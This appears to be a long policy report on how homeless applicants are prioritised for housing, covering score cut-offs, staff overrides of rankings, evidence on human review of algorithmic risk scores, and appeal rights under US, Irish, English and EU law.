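San Francisco publishes its cut-offs. Its questionnaire gives scores of up to 160 for the length of a person's homelessness, their vulnerability and their barriers to housing. The San Francisco Department of Homelessness and Supportive Housing's *San Francisco Coordinated Entry Prioritization Memo* (2026) contains the ranges that took effect on 28 January 2026:

| Group | Score for a short-term rent subsidy | Score for supportive housing | Expected share qualifying for supportive housing |
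|---|---|---|---|
| Families | 90–114 | 115–160 | under 10% |
| Adults | none | 123–160 | 10–20% |
| Adults on county assistance | none | 90–122 | about 20% |
| Veterans | none | 90–160 | about 40% |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 0–90 | 123–160 | about 20% |

The department sets the score ranges based on the number of households in the system, the spread of their scores and the homes it expects to have. A cut-off therefore reflects supply as much as need. A veteran needed 70 points for supportive housing in late 2022 and needs 90 now. A veteran who scores 75 today does not qualify, though by the city's own measure they are in as much danger as one who scored 75 in 2022. People who qualified before a cut-off changed keep their status.

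A family with 115 points is in line for a permanent home, while a family with 114 is in line for a temporary subsidy. No questionnaire that depends on trust and memory can reliably distinguish between those two scores. Newman (2026) reported in *S.F. rethinks rapid rehousing after 1/2 end up homeless again* that a review by the city's controller found mixed long-term results for the two-year subsidy programme. This does not show that the subsidy failed, since more of its users might have become homeless again without it.

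The ranges for young people are odder, because a higher score can disqualify someone from help. Someone aged 20 with 90 points can get a rent subsidy if they are not on a fixed income. With 91 points, they get neither the subsidy nor supportive housing, and they need 123 to qualify for anything again. Until January, the subsidy went to those with 115 to 122 points, who now get neither. The department made the change because it expected more subsidies to become available, and it may have good reasons for helping young people with fewer problems. Still, a young person can lose help by reporting one more hardship, and a caseworker who has read the memo has a reason to advise them not to report it. Because the ranges are public, outsiders can at least see this and object.

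Applicants who score below the ranges receive what the San Francisco Department of Homelessness and Supportive Housing calls problem solving, such as relocation support or help with moving costs. The department describes this as a path to permanent housing. Chris Callandrillo, whose non-profit runs one of the city's assessment offices, told The Frisc that staff have to say, "You don't qualify for housing and we don't have anything else for you." Someone with high needs and a low score can have the result reviewed, but only a case manager, clinician or provider can request the review, not the applicant. This makes a correction less likely for people with little support.

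The city has been trying to replace this system since 2022. That July, consultants reported that service providers and homeless people found the questions and scores confusing, invasive and unfair, although officials thought the questionnaire identified need well. The consultants also found that Latino people made up 30% of the homeless population but 20% of those who filled in the forms, and that housing providers were 30% more likely to reject referred Black people than referred White people. Changing the score would solve neither problem, because the first arises before people are assessed and the second after they are matched with housing.

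In January 2023 a working group of officials, homelessness workers and community members recommended abolishing the scores and priorities and putting everyone on the waiting list automatically. People would still fill in a questionnaire, with new questions about matters such as discrimination and past evictions, but they would have less reason to exaggerate if no score depended on their answers. The list would still need an order, and without priorities the obvious choices are waiting time and a lottery. Since implementation began in May 2023, the city has opened more access points and standardised staff training, but it has not set up the grievance committee the group wanted. In March 2025 it hired a contractor to study the questionnaire. The department now expects the redesign to produce a single list on which it matches households "in order of priority", although the working group had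 recommended abolishing priorities.

### When staff depart from the list

Interviews can reveal that staff work around a ranking, but rarely how often. The Audit Office of New South Wales could measure this because it had the offer records. When a home becomes vacant in the state, software sorts suitable applicants into six ranks based on more than 30 categories of need, and then by days on the register. An allocations officer works down the list but can bypass a household that the home would not suit, for example because someone needs wheelchair access, and record this in the system. Staff bypassed about three households for every one they shortlisted. The officer can also ignore the list and choose an applicant directly, which the department calls a manual allocation.

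Manual allocations, which bypass the software, made up 31% of offers in 2023–24 and around 90% in Northern New South Wales. Staff used them for people who had spent too long in a motel room without a kitchen, people in danger from a violent partner, and families at risk of having a child taken into care. In the north, the department was also closing temporary villages it had opened after major floods. These are good reasons to move someone up, but the published ranking no longer describes how most people in the north get homes, and applicants near the top may wait while offers go to others.

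The 31% overstates the number of people who jumped the queue. About 65% of manual allocations went to applicants or transferring tenants who already had priority, and 20% to people on the general lists. Most of the rest involved household members taking over a tenancy, for instance after the main tenant died. On these figures, about 6% of all offers were manual allocations to people without priority status. The other manual allocations still need checking, because staff who choose one priority applicant by hand may be passing over another who ranks higher.

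The department had written instructions on when to make a manual allocation and how to record it. It had no guidance on choosing between two people with urgent needs, and nobody at its head office routinely monitored how many such allocations staff made or why. One of the non-profit landlords had done better, with a working group on priority allocations and a set order of priority among the groups that received manual allocations. Shelter NSW, in *‘Inefficient and inequitable’*, wrote that people familiar with the system would not be surprised by the audit.

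In neighbouring Queensland, auditors asked for such controls after finding in 2022–23 that each local office kept its own list of urgent cases, without standard criteria. The housing department then wrote criteria, set up a statewide approval system and reported that it had carried out all eight of the auditors' recommendations. The Queensland Audit Office's *Follow-up audit* (2026) found that the department had fully carried out four.

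In Queensland, only an area manager may approve a request for priority, but the software lets officers proceed without that approval or get it by email. The department checked 100 priority decisions from 2024 and found too little detail to support 25 of them. If it picked the 100 at random, the share among all priority decisions that year was probably between 17% and 34%. The department did not repeat the check in 2025.

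Staff are supposed to review each priority case every six weeks, because an emergency may pass. When the department caught up on reviews between June and December 2025, it found many people who no longer qualified, and the number of priority cases fell from 2,160 to 150. Many applicants had presumably stayed ahead of others for longer than they should have. The Queensland Audit Office found that 66% of cases were overdue for review at the end of December, compared with 41% in the department's 2024 check, and concluded that performance had declined. But 66% of 150 is only about 100 cases, far fewer than must have been overdue in June.

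The London Assembly Housing Committee asked 33 local authorities for information about waiting times and the rules that disqualify applicants. The replies were often incomplete and hard to compare, and there was too little data on waiting times by group to tell which groups were losing out. The committee also surveyed people who had applied for social housing, but warned that respondents had chosen to take part and did not represent everyone on the waiting lists. People with a bad experience may have been more likely to answer, so the survey is better for identifying problems than for measuring how common they are.

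### A log that someone reads

The Australian audits make a strong case for logging overrides and show how a log can fail. New South Wales had instructions for recording manual allocations, but no central office looked for patterns in them. Queensland had an approval rule that its software did not enforce. A useful log would have to be compulsory, with the software blocking any out-of-order offer until an officer had entered the reason and a second person had approved it. If an office passes over Ruth for a flat, the entry should identify both her and the person who got it, and give a reason that someone can verify, such as stairs she can't climb, rather than just "not suitable".

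The entry should also identify who asked for the exception. Two of the 13 Los Angeles policymakers said that politicians intervene in individual cases. One recalled such a case, in which the client's score made no difference: "We had to move forward with what they were wanting us to do." A caseworker is in no position to refuse a politician, but might find it easier to point out that the politician's name would appear on a form.

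Staff fill in the log themselves, so it has the same weakness as a questionnaire. In New South Wales, an applicant who refuses a second offer without an acceptable reason is removed from the register, and the auditors found that officers may record an offer as withdrawn to spare the applicant. This is humane, but it hides how many people refuse the homes they are offered. In Queensland, where staff enter review dates by hand, the department found in 2024 that the dates were current in only 57% of cases. Software should record dates automatically, and someone from outside the office should compare a random sample of entries with the case files. With a sample of 400, the reviewer could estimate the share of poorly explained decisions to within about four or five percentage points.

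A central team could then compare offices. If one office overrides the list in 90% of cases and its neighbour in 10%, the first may have careless staff, or it may be dealing with a local emergency such as a flood. If many offices give the same reason for overrides, the allocation rule probably needs changing. For example, officials could add a category for families stuck in motels instead of making thousands of individual exceptions. A very low override rate also needs explaining. One Los Angeles policymaker warned that staff under time pressure can turn "a suggestion or a preference" into a rule. Johnston and colleagues recommend tracking how often matchers follow a tool's suggestions, and using the cases where they don't to improve the tool.

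Their interviews are weaker evidence on whether people would welcome such a tool. Four of the 13 policymakers were more positive about AI matching afterwards, and none were less positive. But an AI specialist had just shown them the projected benefits of a method that two of the paper's authors had helped design, without dwelling on its assumptions. The researchers had also recruited everyone through a contact at LAHSA. The policymakers' accounts of inflated answers and calls from politicians are more persuasive, because they reflect badly on a system the policymakers help run. Still, interviews with 13 people can't establish how often politicians call, which would require a log of the calls.

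## Experiments on people who review algorithmic advice

Many laws and agencies allow automated advice only if a person checks it, on the assumption that the person will catch the errors. A log of overrides is not enough to test this assumption, because it shows how often staff departed from a ranking but not whether they were right to. Researchers need cases where they know the advice was wrong, or two similar groups of cases, only one of which came with advice.

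Human review can also add errors. Suppose software ranks 1,000 applicants and misplaces 100 of them. A reviewer who corrects 60% of the wrong placements and mistakenly changes 5% of the right ones fixes 60 errors and creates 45. If the software had misplaced only 50 people, the same reviewer would fix 30 errors and create about 48. An agency that counts only the corrections would consider both reviews a success, even though the second added more errors than it fixed.

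### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias is the tendency to follow software even when available information shows that it is wrong. Ruth's caseworker makes an error of omission if Ruth's score is too low and the caseworker overlooks her heart condition because the software did not flag it. The caseworker makes an error of commission if the software wrongly flags another applicant and the caseworker refers him despite contrary evidence in his file. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites earlier research that links automation bias to complex tasks and time pressure. It also describes the opposite fault, algorithm aversion, in which people ignore useful advice after seeing the software make a mistake.

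People may also trust simple software too much. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) analyses Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers on benefit decisions, and suggests that they may rely on it too heavily because they think it merely "implements the law". This is an argument, not an experimental finding, but it would apply to the eligibility filter that wrongly removed Ruth because of her hospital stay, since a caseworker might question a predicted risk but not a legal definition.

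Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. It can lead to unfair decisions even when the scores are fair. Suppose software wrongly gives low scores to ten people in each of two groups, and staff correct eight of the errors in one group but only four in the other. Two people in the first group and six in the second still have the wrong score, and an audit of the software alone would not reveal this difference.

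In Dutch experiments, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. They were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, a pattern called selective adherence. They did not follow algorithms more than they followed human experts. The researchers took this as a lack of automation bias, although people could defer too much to both. A later experiment with Dutch civil servants, soon after the childcare benefits scandal, did not find selective adherence. The scandal may have made officials more careful in general, or only in an experiment about discrimination.

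### Professionals with fair and unfair advice

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested oversight on 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Most of the researchers work for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The experiment had three stages:

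1. The researchers had 528 people play job or loan applicants. These people added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back.
2. The researchers trained models to predict the results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, among other facts, while the "fair" ones left those two out.
3. Each professional chose between two applicants, twelve times. About a third had no advice, a third had advice from a fair model and a third from a generic one. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed.

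The professionals knew whether their model was the fair or the generic one, and the researchers had warned them that relying on the generic model could lead them to discriminate. They were still as likely to follow it as the fair one. Without advice, they favoured women over men. The fair model removed that preference, while the generic model, which strongly favoured men, led them to favour men too. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians.

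EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the research for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion, although the professionals did not follow the advice blindly. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the model. They rejected much of the advice, but they rejected discriminatory advice no more often than other advice, so a high override rate is poor evidence that oversight works.

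In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said their role was to represent their employer, and they did not seem willing to challenge its guidelines. They also complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the model's had turned out well, and asked for better guidance on when to override the model.

### Screeners who saw the wrong score

Staff did much better at Allegheny County's child maltreatment hotline, where they decide which reports to investigate. Since August 2016 they have had a risk score from 1 to 20, produced by a different model from the county's housing score. For a time, a software fault gave the model wrong inputs, often zeros in place of real history, so some displayed scores were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the staff's decisions, using data on 11,802 reports.

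When the screen showed a score from 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of the reports whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families in the first group and 15% of those in the second.

Staff were worse at catching scores that were too high. The software labelled an investigation mandatory if the child's predicted risk of being placed in foster care was in the top range, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to decline it. Staff investigated 66% of all reports with this label and 57% of those labelled by mistake. Below the top range, there was little sign that staff corrected scores that were too high. A housing office has to catch both kinds of error, because giving someone a home on the basis of an inflated score takes it away from another applicant.

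These results do not show that the screeners recognised wrong scores, because a screener who ignored the score and relied on the phone call and the family's file would also have investigated many of the underrated families. Staff did use the score, since the share of mandatory-rated cases they investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards. They seem to have combined it with other evidence, which protected families when the score was wrong, and a reviewer who had only the score could not have done this.

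Staff judgement may also have reduced racial disparities. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, cites earlier research on the same hotline. In that research, the gap between the shares of Black and White children investigated was 9%, but would have been 20% if the county had followed the algorithm alone. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the investigation rates of Black and White children changed only slightly after the tool's launch. The findings are compatible because the first compares staff decisions with the algorithm's, while the second compares staff decisions before and after the launch.

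### A randomised trial

The hotline research was retrospective, so unrecorded differences between the reports could have affected its results. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, avoided that problem with a randomised trial in a large Colorado county. From November 2020 to March 2022, teams of about five social workers could see a risk score only for randomly selected families. The trial covered 4,681 children. The teams were free to ignore the score but consulted it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

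Children whose families had been assigned a score had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries afterwards. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations. The teams did not investigate more families overall, or more of the children with high scores, so the improvement seems to have come from better choices about which families to investigate. Their notes suggest that the score saved them effort piecing together a family's history and let them focus more on what had changed.

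The evidence for the main result is only moderately strong. The p-value for the index is 0.046, just under the usual 0.05 limit, and the researchers chose the six components in advance but not the index itself. The trial also tested the effect of giving software to human decision-makers, whereas oversight laws depend on human review improving an algorithm's decisions. The law and practical constraints ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided alone. Grimon and Mills estimate that staff with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but this estimate relies on modelling rather than on the random assignment.

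### Explanations and deciding first

There is little evidence that explanations help staff recognise a bad score, though officials often hope they will. In the European experiment, everyone who received advice also saw how much each fact had counted, including gender and nationality. Those who used the generic model could see that it favoured an applicant for being a man, but they still followed it as often as others followed the fair model. Nobody received advice without an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanations helped.

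Neither child welfare tool explained its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation might have exposed the software fault in Allegheny County, but might also have led staff to trust the summary and stop checking the original records. For a housing score, showing which records are missing might be more useful than explaining the score. "No hospital records found" would prompt Ruth's caseworker to ask her about her health, while a list of the facts that lowered her score might only make the score look well founded.

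Another idea is to have staff decide before they see the score. The Colorado teams heard the full allegation before anyone looked up the score, but they decided after seeing it. Every case followed this order, so the trial cannot show whether it mattered.

A housing office could cheaply try having caseworkers write down how urgently each client needs a home, and why, before opening the score. An auditor could then see in which cases a caseworker's judgment differed from the score, and whether the caseworker changed their mind after seeing it.

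### Green's case against human oversight

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies that call for a person to check an algorithm's individual decisions. Green argues that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies expect, and that the policies therefore make flawed algorithms look acceptable. Officials can adopt a doubtful tool because someone will supervise it, and when it causes harm, they and the supplier can blame the employee who approved the decision.

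Green would require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the task, and to provide evidence that the proposed human check works. The public would have to review and approve the justification and evidence before the agency could use the algorithm. If an algorithm is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights, the agency should not use it, whoever checks its results.

The child welfare studies show exceptions to the first criticism, including the Allegheny hotline, whose screening tool is one of those Green singles out as controversial. But the second criticism still applies there. Overrides protected some families from wrong scores but did not fix the software, and a county that trusted its staff to catch every error would have had less reason to look for the fault. The Colorado trial is the kind of evidence that Green's proposal would require an agency to produce.

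Shifting blame to reviewers is a particular danger when they can do little. Dutch officials who manually checked childcare benefit claims could not see why the model had selected those claims. Their approval did little to protect parents, but it meant the officials could be blamed. A housing caseworker who must approve a ranking without seeing the records behind it would be in a similar position.

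Green's proposal is harder to apply to housing, because an office that rejects a score must still rank its applicants somehow. The office should have to justify whatever it uses instead, whether an older questionnaire, a queue or staff judgement, by the same standard as the score.

### What a reviewer needs

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the screeners' success. Screeners could hear the caller and open the original records, had time to do so, and had learned to make decisions before the score existed. They could also depart from the score, though sometimes only with a supervisor's approval. The European interviews suggest that feedback on past decisions also helps. No experiment described here varied any of these conditions, so nobody knows how much each one matters.

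Housing reviewers often lack independent information. The matcher may know Ruth only from the database, and the caseworker who knows her may have no say in the match. Even her caseworker has only part of the information the decision requires. A screener can judge one family's danger from that family's file, but moving Ruth up the list means judging that she needs a home more than the people she would overtake, so a reviewer would need at least a summary of their cases.

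Time may be less of an obstacle than it seems, since the Colorado teams decided each case within minutes. But typically one member looked up records while another took notes, and a housing caseworker who checks a list alone, between other duties, has no such help. Fewer staff will have experience of deciding without a score as those who remember the old system leave, so new staff could practise on files with the score hidden.

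Authority to depart from the ranking is also limited. In Allegheny County's housing system, for example, strict eligibility rules leave staff little room to move anyone up or down. Even staff who are free to override may feel that they can do so only occasionally. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a caseworker with a fixed number of overrides. With one override and two cases to decide, the caseworker should use it on the first case only if

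gain now ≥ chance that the next case offers a gain × average size of that gain

Suppose there is a 50% chance that an override would help in the next case, and that it would then raise someone's chance of leaving homelessness by 0.30 on average. The expected gain from saving the override is 0.15. If using it today would raise the chance by only 0.10, the caseworker should save it and accept a ranking they know is wrong. So staff who follow a ranking don't always agree with it.

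Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from St. Louis for 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers placed households in emergency shelters or in transitional housing, which is scarcer and more stable. There was no score, so the researchers inferred the usual rule from past placements and counted departures from it as overrides. When about four more transitional places than usual had come free in the previous week, the odds that caseworkers sent a household to a shelter against the usual rule were 19% lower. The odds of any departure from the rule were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, though this may be because Monday's cases were different.

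These patterns suggest that an applicant's chance of an exception depends partly on how full the system is that week, though they do not prove that staff ration their overrides. An override log should therefore record how many places were free. Otherwise, an auditor might take a month with few overrides as a sign that staff trusted the score, when in fact no places were free.

Feedback is probably the hardest condition to meet in housing. A caseworker may hear that a tenancy has failed, but is unlikely to learn what happened to the person who did not get the home. The office could send reviewers regular reports on the people they moved up and the people they passed over. It would have to wait a year or more for the outcomes, but it could report errors in the records within days, such as a hospital stay entered as an exit from homelessness.

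### Testing review in a housing office

All this evidence comes from other kinds of work, or from housing work that didn't involve a score. The professionals in the European experiment were paid about five euros to choose between strangers online. Both child welfare studies involved real decisions, but these were about which families to investigate, and the Colorado county is 92% White. Short experiments also cannot show what staff will do once a tool becomes routine. In a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, benefits caseworkers tended to use an AI chatbot less over time, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*.

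A housing office could run its own experiment without putting any applicant at risk. It could give caseworkers past files with the names removed and insert a wrong score into about one in ten, since caseworkers would soon become more suspicious than they are at work if half the scores were wrong. Some caseworkers, chosen at random, would see the score first, and the others would see it only after writing down their own judgement. The office would then count how many wrong scores each group missed and how many correct ones it changed.

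## Rights of appeal, and what happens when they are used

If a caseworker does not notice a wrong score, the applicant may be the only person left who can. For Ruth, the applicant who sleeps in her car, a successful appeal needs six things:

1. She learns that the office has made a decision about her, such as filtering her out of a match.
2. She learns the reason, in enough detail to dispute it.
3. She can see the answers and records that the office used.
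4. Someone who did not make the decision, and who has the power to change it, looks at it again.
5. That person has a deadline, ideally one that falls before the home is gone.
6. If she wins, she gets something for it, such as her place on the list.

Laws and local policies tend to cover who reviews an appeal and the deadline in the most detail. They are usually weaker on notice and on what a person receives after winning an appeal.

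Ireland's waiting lists show how much depends on notice. Councils write to applicants to check that they still qualify, and may close the application of anyone who does not reply. They did this to 5,626 households in 2024, according to Dublin Inquirer's *For people who miss a letter and lose their place* (2026). Between 2016 and 2019, failure to reply accounted for 42% of closed applications. Sarah Stephens joined Dublin's list in 2007 and failed to return a form in 2013, when she was severely depressed after a stillbirth. She found out the following year that she was off the list, and says staff told her an appeal would not help.

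The Irish government now plans a statutory right of appeal. Its housing department did not answer when asked whether appeals would have a time limit. A limit of a few weeks from the date of the decision would have shut out Stephens before she knew there was anything to appeal, much like the Indian families whose ration cards the state cancelled without notice. Some Irish councils already put people back on the housing list if they respond soon enough. One councillor described an applicant who, after a long battle, regained their original position because the council had written to an old address.

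### Why American law protects tenants better than applicants

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that New York had to hold a hearing before it stopped a family's welfare payments. The family had to get timely notice with reasons, a chance to speak and to question hostile witnesses, and an impartial decision-maker. It could also bring a lawyer. The Court's main concern was that a family wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while it argued its case.

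Ruth has nowhere to live while she appeals, but *Goldberg* probably doesn't help her. Two years later, in *Board of Regents v. Roth*, the Court explained that the Constitution protects a benefit as property only if a person has a "legitimate claim of entitlement" to it, and that needing or hoping for it is not enough. Public housing tenants have such a claim, but applicants usually don't, because no law promises a home to everyone who meets the conditions. The Supreme Court has never settled whether applicants for benefits can have such a claim.

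An older ruling, *Holmes v. New York City Housing Authority* (1968), may be more useful to people on waiting lists. The authority received about 90,000 applications a year and could admit about 10,000 families. A federal appeals court held that due process required it to select people by "ascertainable standards", and to choose among equally qualified applicants in some reasonable way, such as by lot or by date of application. The ruling doesn't give applicants a personal hearing, but it lets them challenge a rule that is too vague to check. The 2023 Los Angeles matching rule, which ranked people by time homeless "and/or" time enrolled, would be hard to defend by that standard.

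Federal regulations also distinguish between applicants and current recipients in the voucher programme, which subsidises rents in private homes. If a housing authority refuses an applicant a voucher or a place on the waiting list, it must promptly send a notice with brief reasons and offer an informal review. The reviewer cannot be the person who made the decision or that person's subordinate, and the applicant may object orally or in writing. Someone who stands to lose a voucher gets a fuller hearing, with the right to examine the authority's documents and question its witnesses. For public housing, an authority must offer an informal hearing to any applicant it finds ineligible.

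Informal reviews work reasonably well for an applicant whose income the authority has miscalculated. They do much less for someone who is too far down the waiting list, because a low rank does not count as a refusal. The voucher regulations also let authorities decline to review "general policy issues or class grievances", so an applicant cannot use an informal review to argue that the ranking rule is faulty.

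### Federal requirements for coordinated entry in late 2026

HUD's 2017 notice on coordinated entry is the main federal source on appeals in homelessness programmes. Texas Homeless Network (2018) explained to local agencies that their written policies must include a process for appealing coordinated entry decisions, and that staff must tell people they can file a discrimination complaint. The notice leaves local bodies to decide the deadlines, the reviewer's powers and the remedy.

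HUD (2026) confirmed in guidance dated 16 June that the notice is still in force. In November 2025, however, HUD's *Withdrawal of Notice on Prioritizing Persons Experiencing Chronic Homelessness* (2025) cancelled the federal guidance on whom to house first. Communities no longer have to reserve all their permanent supportive housing for chronically homeless people, though existing projects must keep to the conditions in their grant agreements. Every household must still include someone with a disability. An applicant who wants to show that staff broke the rules now depends more on the local written policy and on being able to get a copy.

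A federal court in Rhode Island struck down several of HUD's new funding criteria on 20 November 2026. One was a $1.3 billion reserve for programmes that had never had federal money (Barnett, 2026, *Homelessness Agency Shuffles Project List to Include More Housing*). HUD can still appeal. The ruling affects which programmes get money, and therefore how many homes there are to allocate, but it does not affect the duty to have an appeal process.

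People already in a programme have more detailed protections. The non-profit Homebase lists them in its *Continuum of Care Grievance Policy Frequently Asked Questions*: written rules, a written decision, and at least one appeal to someone who was not involved in that decision. Homebase treats these as requirements for every grievance policy, including those for coordinated entry. But for most of them it cites a regulation that, like *Goldberg*, concerns ending assistance to people who already receive it. An applicant whom staff never referred might struggle to rely on that regulation.

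### Alameda County's procedure

Alameda County, across the bay from San Francisco, has a fairly complete local policy, Alameda County's *Coordinated Entry Grievance Policy* (2021), which it last revised in May 2025. A person can file a grievance about any part of coordinated entry, including assessment, prioritisation and referral. It then proceeds as follows:

1. The person complains to the access point, the office or outreach team that served them. They may have help and bring an advocate.
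2. Someone more senior than the staff member concerned reviews the complaint and replies in writing within 14 days, with a proposed resolution if one is warranted.
3. A person who is dissatisfied can appeal to the county's housing and homelessness department by phone, post or email.
4. Within 10 business days, the department either finds that the access point handled the matter properly or opens an investigation.
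5. An investigation can confirm the first decision or replace it. It has no deadline.

Suppose Ruth lives in Alameda County and the software has filtered her out of a match because a clerk recorded her hospital stay as an exit from homelessness. The policy requires staff to tell her at enrolment how to complain, but it does not require them to tell her about the match. Even if she hears about the match the same day, she may wait about four weeks to learn whether the county will investigate. The policy does not pause the referral in the meantime, give her a right to see her record, or mention restoring a lost place.

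The appeal may also be narrower than it looks. According to an Alameda County guide for participants, the department considers whether the access point handled the grievance properly and followed the policy. An appeal could therefore fail if the software correctly applied a bad rule, since everyone may have followed the policy. The Dutch parents who appealed against all-or-nothing repayment lost for much the same reason.

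Few people seem to file a grievance. Homebase's *Alameda County 2024-2025 Coordinated Entry System Evaluation* (2025) drew on focus groups with clients and staff. Many clients did not know that the grievance process existed, and others feared that a complaint would lose them their chance of a home. Nobody gave a direct example of retaliation, but even an unfounded fear can stop people from complaining. Staff were unsure how the process worked, so they often avoided the subject. They also have inconsistent documents to work from, since Homebase's own guide gives 7 days for the first reply and the policy gives 14.

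High caseloads make this worse. Some workers had 200 to 300 households each, against a target of about 100. Spending one hour a month on each of 250 households would take more than six full working weeks. A worker with that caseload is unlikely to look for a wrong date in Ruth's file.

An earlier evaluation recommended an ombudsman, an independent official who would investigate complaints. The county liked the idea but had no money for it, and in July 2025 it was still looking into funding, according to Alameda County Health's *Coordinated Entry Evaluation Staffing and Grievances* (2025). Until the county finds funding, the department that runs coordinated entry will also decide the appeals against it.

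### Los Angeles and two other counties

LAHSA's *Grievance Support* requires applicants in Los Angeles to complete their service provider's entire grievance process before they go to LAHSA, unless the provider fails to finish it. The provider has three business days to contact them. These instructions do not mention scores or rank. The grievance notice in LAHSA's *About CES* is about abuse and mistreatment at contracted facilities.

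LA Family Housing, a large provider, handles grievances in stages. Under its *Participant Grievance and Complaint Policies and Procedures* (2023), a programme director meets the person and replies in writing within three business days. A senior manager can review the case within another ten. After that, LAHSA will check only whether the provider followed its own procedure. The examples of grievances include bad food, harassment and wrongful removal from a programme, all of which a provider can put right. But a provider cannot change the threshold for supportive housing or undo a match made by LAHSA's central team, so Ruth could win at every stage and be no closer to a home.

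Los Angeles County is taking over LAHSA's duties, which gives it a chance to create a better appeal process. The county already has a separate process for its Housing for Health programme, described in the LA County Department of Health Services' *Community Liaison/Grievances*, but that process is for people already in the programme.

Hennepin County, which includes Minneapolis, explicitly lets people dispute their score and the type of housing they have been listed for. Its *Coordinated Entry System Grievance and Appeals Process* (2018) promises an investigation and an answer within ten business days. San Luis Obispo County in California allows appeals only from people whom a housing provider has turned down after a referral, but its *Coordinated Entry System Appeals Process* is unusual in specifying what people receive if they win.

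| | Can the applicant dispute a score or rank? | First answer | Further stage | Result of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alameda | Yes | 14 days | County replies in 10 business days; no deadline for an investigation | A "proposed resolution" |
| LA Family Housing | Not among the listed grounds | 3 business days | Senior manager in 10 business days, then LAHSA on procedure only | Not specified |
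| Hennepin | Yes | 10 business days | None listed | "Recommended solutions" |
| San Luis Obispo | No, only a provider's refusal | No deadline given | None listed | The next vacancy |

San Luis Obispo is also the only one of the four where an appeal can stop the home from going to someone else. The appeal pauses the referral if the refusal rests on a factual mistake, such as a criminal record that belongs to another person or a document the provider overlooked. The case manager has one business day to file the appeal. After two business days without a response, the county treats the refusal as accepted and offers the home to the next person.

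These deadlines keep homes from standing empty, but the case manager is the one who has to meet them. The county emails the refusal and its reasons to the case manager, who decides whether to appeal. If Ruth's case manager is on holiday until Monday, Ruth could lose the apartment without knowing she had been offered it.

### Reviews and complaints in England

English law gives homeless people a much firmer right. Under section 202 of the Housing Act 1996, they can ask for a review of most council decisions about its homelessness duties, and can then appeal to the County Court (Bains 2026, *A Practical Guide to Homelessness Law in England*). The council must give written reasons when it decides against them, and they have 21 days to request a review. A more senior officer who took no part in the decision must carry out the review, normally within eight weeks. The court can overturn the result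 if the council has made a legal error.

This review decides whether the council owes someone a duty, such as finding them temporary accommodation, not who gets the next council flat. A person who disputes their treatment under the allocation scheme can ask the council to review a finding that they do not qualify, or the facts it relied on. But they cannot then appeal to the County Court. They would have to apply for judicial review, which is slower to prepare, expensive without legal aid, and concerned with whether the council acted lawfully.

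Applicants can also complain to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, who investigates councils free of charge. The ten most recent decisions in the ombudsman's *Allocations* are all from 28 and 29 September 2026. The ombudsman closed nine of the complaints after initial enquiries and found no fault in the tenth. Five of the nine had too little evidence of fault, including one from a person who had spent over ten years in temporary accommodation. The ombudsman closed the other four because the matter was before a court, the council had acted as a landlord, part of the complaint was too late and the rest too early, or an investigation could achieve nothing worthwhile.

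Ten cases from two days are too few to estimate a success rate. If a quarter of all complaints succeeded, a run of ten failures would still happen about one time in eighteen. The cases do illustrate the limits of a body that looks for fault, because a council that carefully follows a harsh scheme is not at fault.

A successful complaint may not bring much either. In the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *London Borough of Hackney (25 013 337)* (2026), a man complained that a late section 202 review had left him in unsafe accommodation, and asked for a move. The ombudsman recorded the complaint as upheld, but the remedy was an apology for the delay.

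### Automated decisions under EU data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include cases where a national law authorises the automation and provides suitable safeguards. European regulators cite refusal of housing benefit as an example of a significant effect, and losing priority for a home probably qualifies too.

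A housing office will usually reply that a member of staff makes the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice weakened that defence in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores, and that banks decided whom to lend to. The Court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

The reasoning should also apply to housing where staff fill each vacancy with the highest-scoring person. It seems strongest for people below a cut-off, whose cases staff never look at. If staff regularly depart from the ranking after reading the files, the office has a better defence, and a log of these overrides would help to prove that they do.

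In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on the right to an explanation of automated decisions, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on their data. A copy of the formula would not be enough, but Dun & Bradstreet could explain how different data would have changed the result. If it claimed that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the information to a court or regulator, which would decide what the customer could see.

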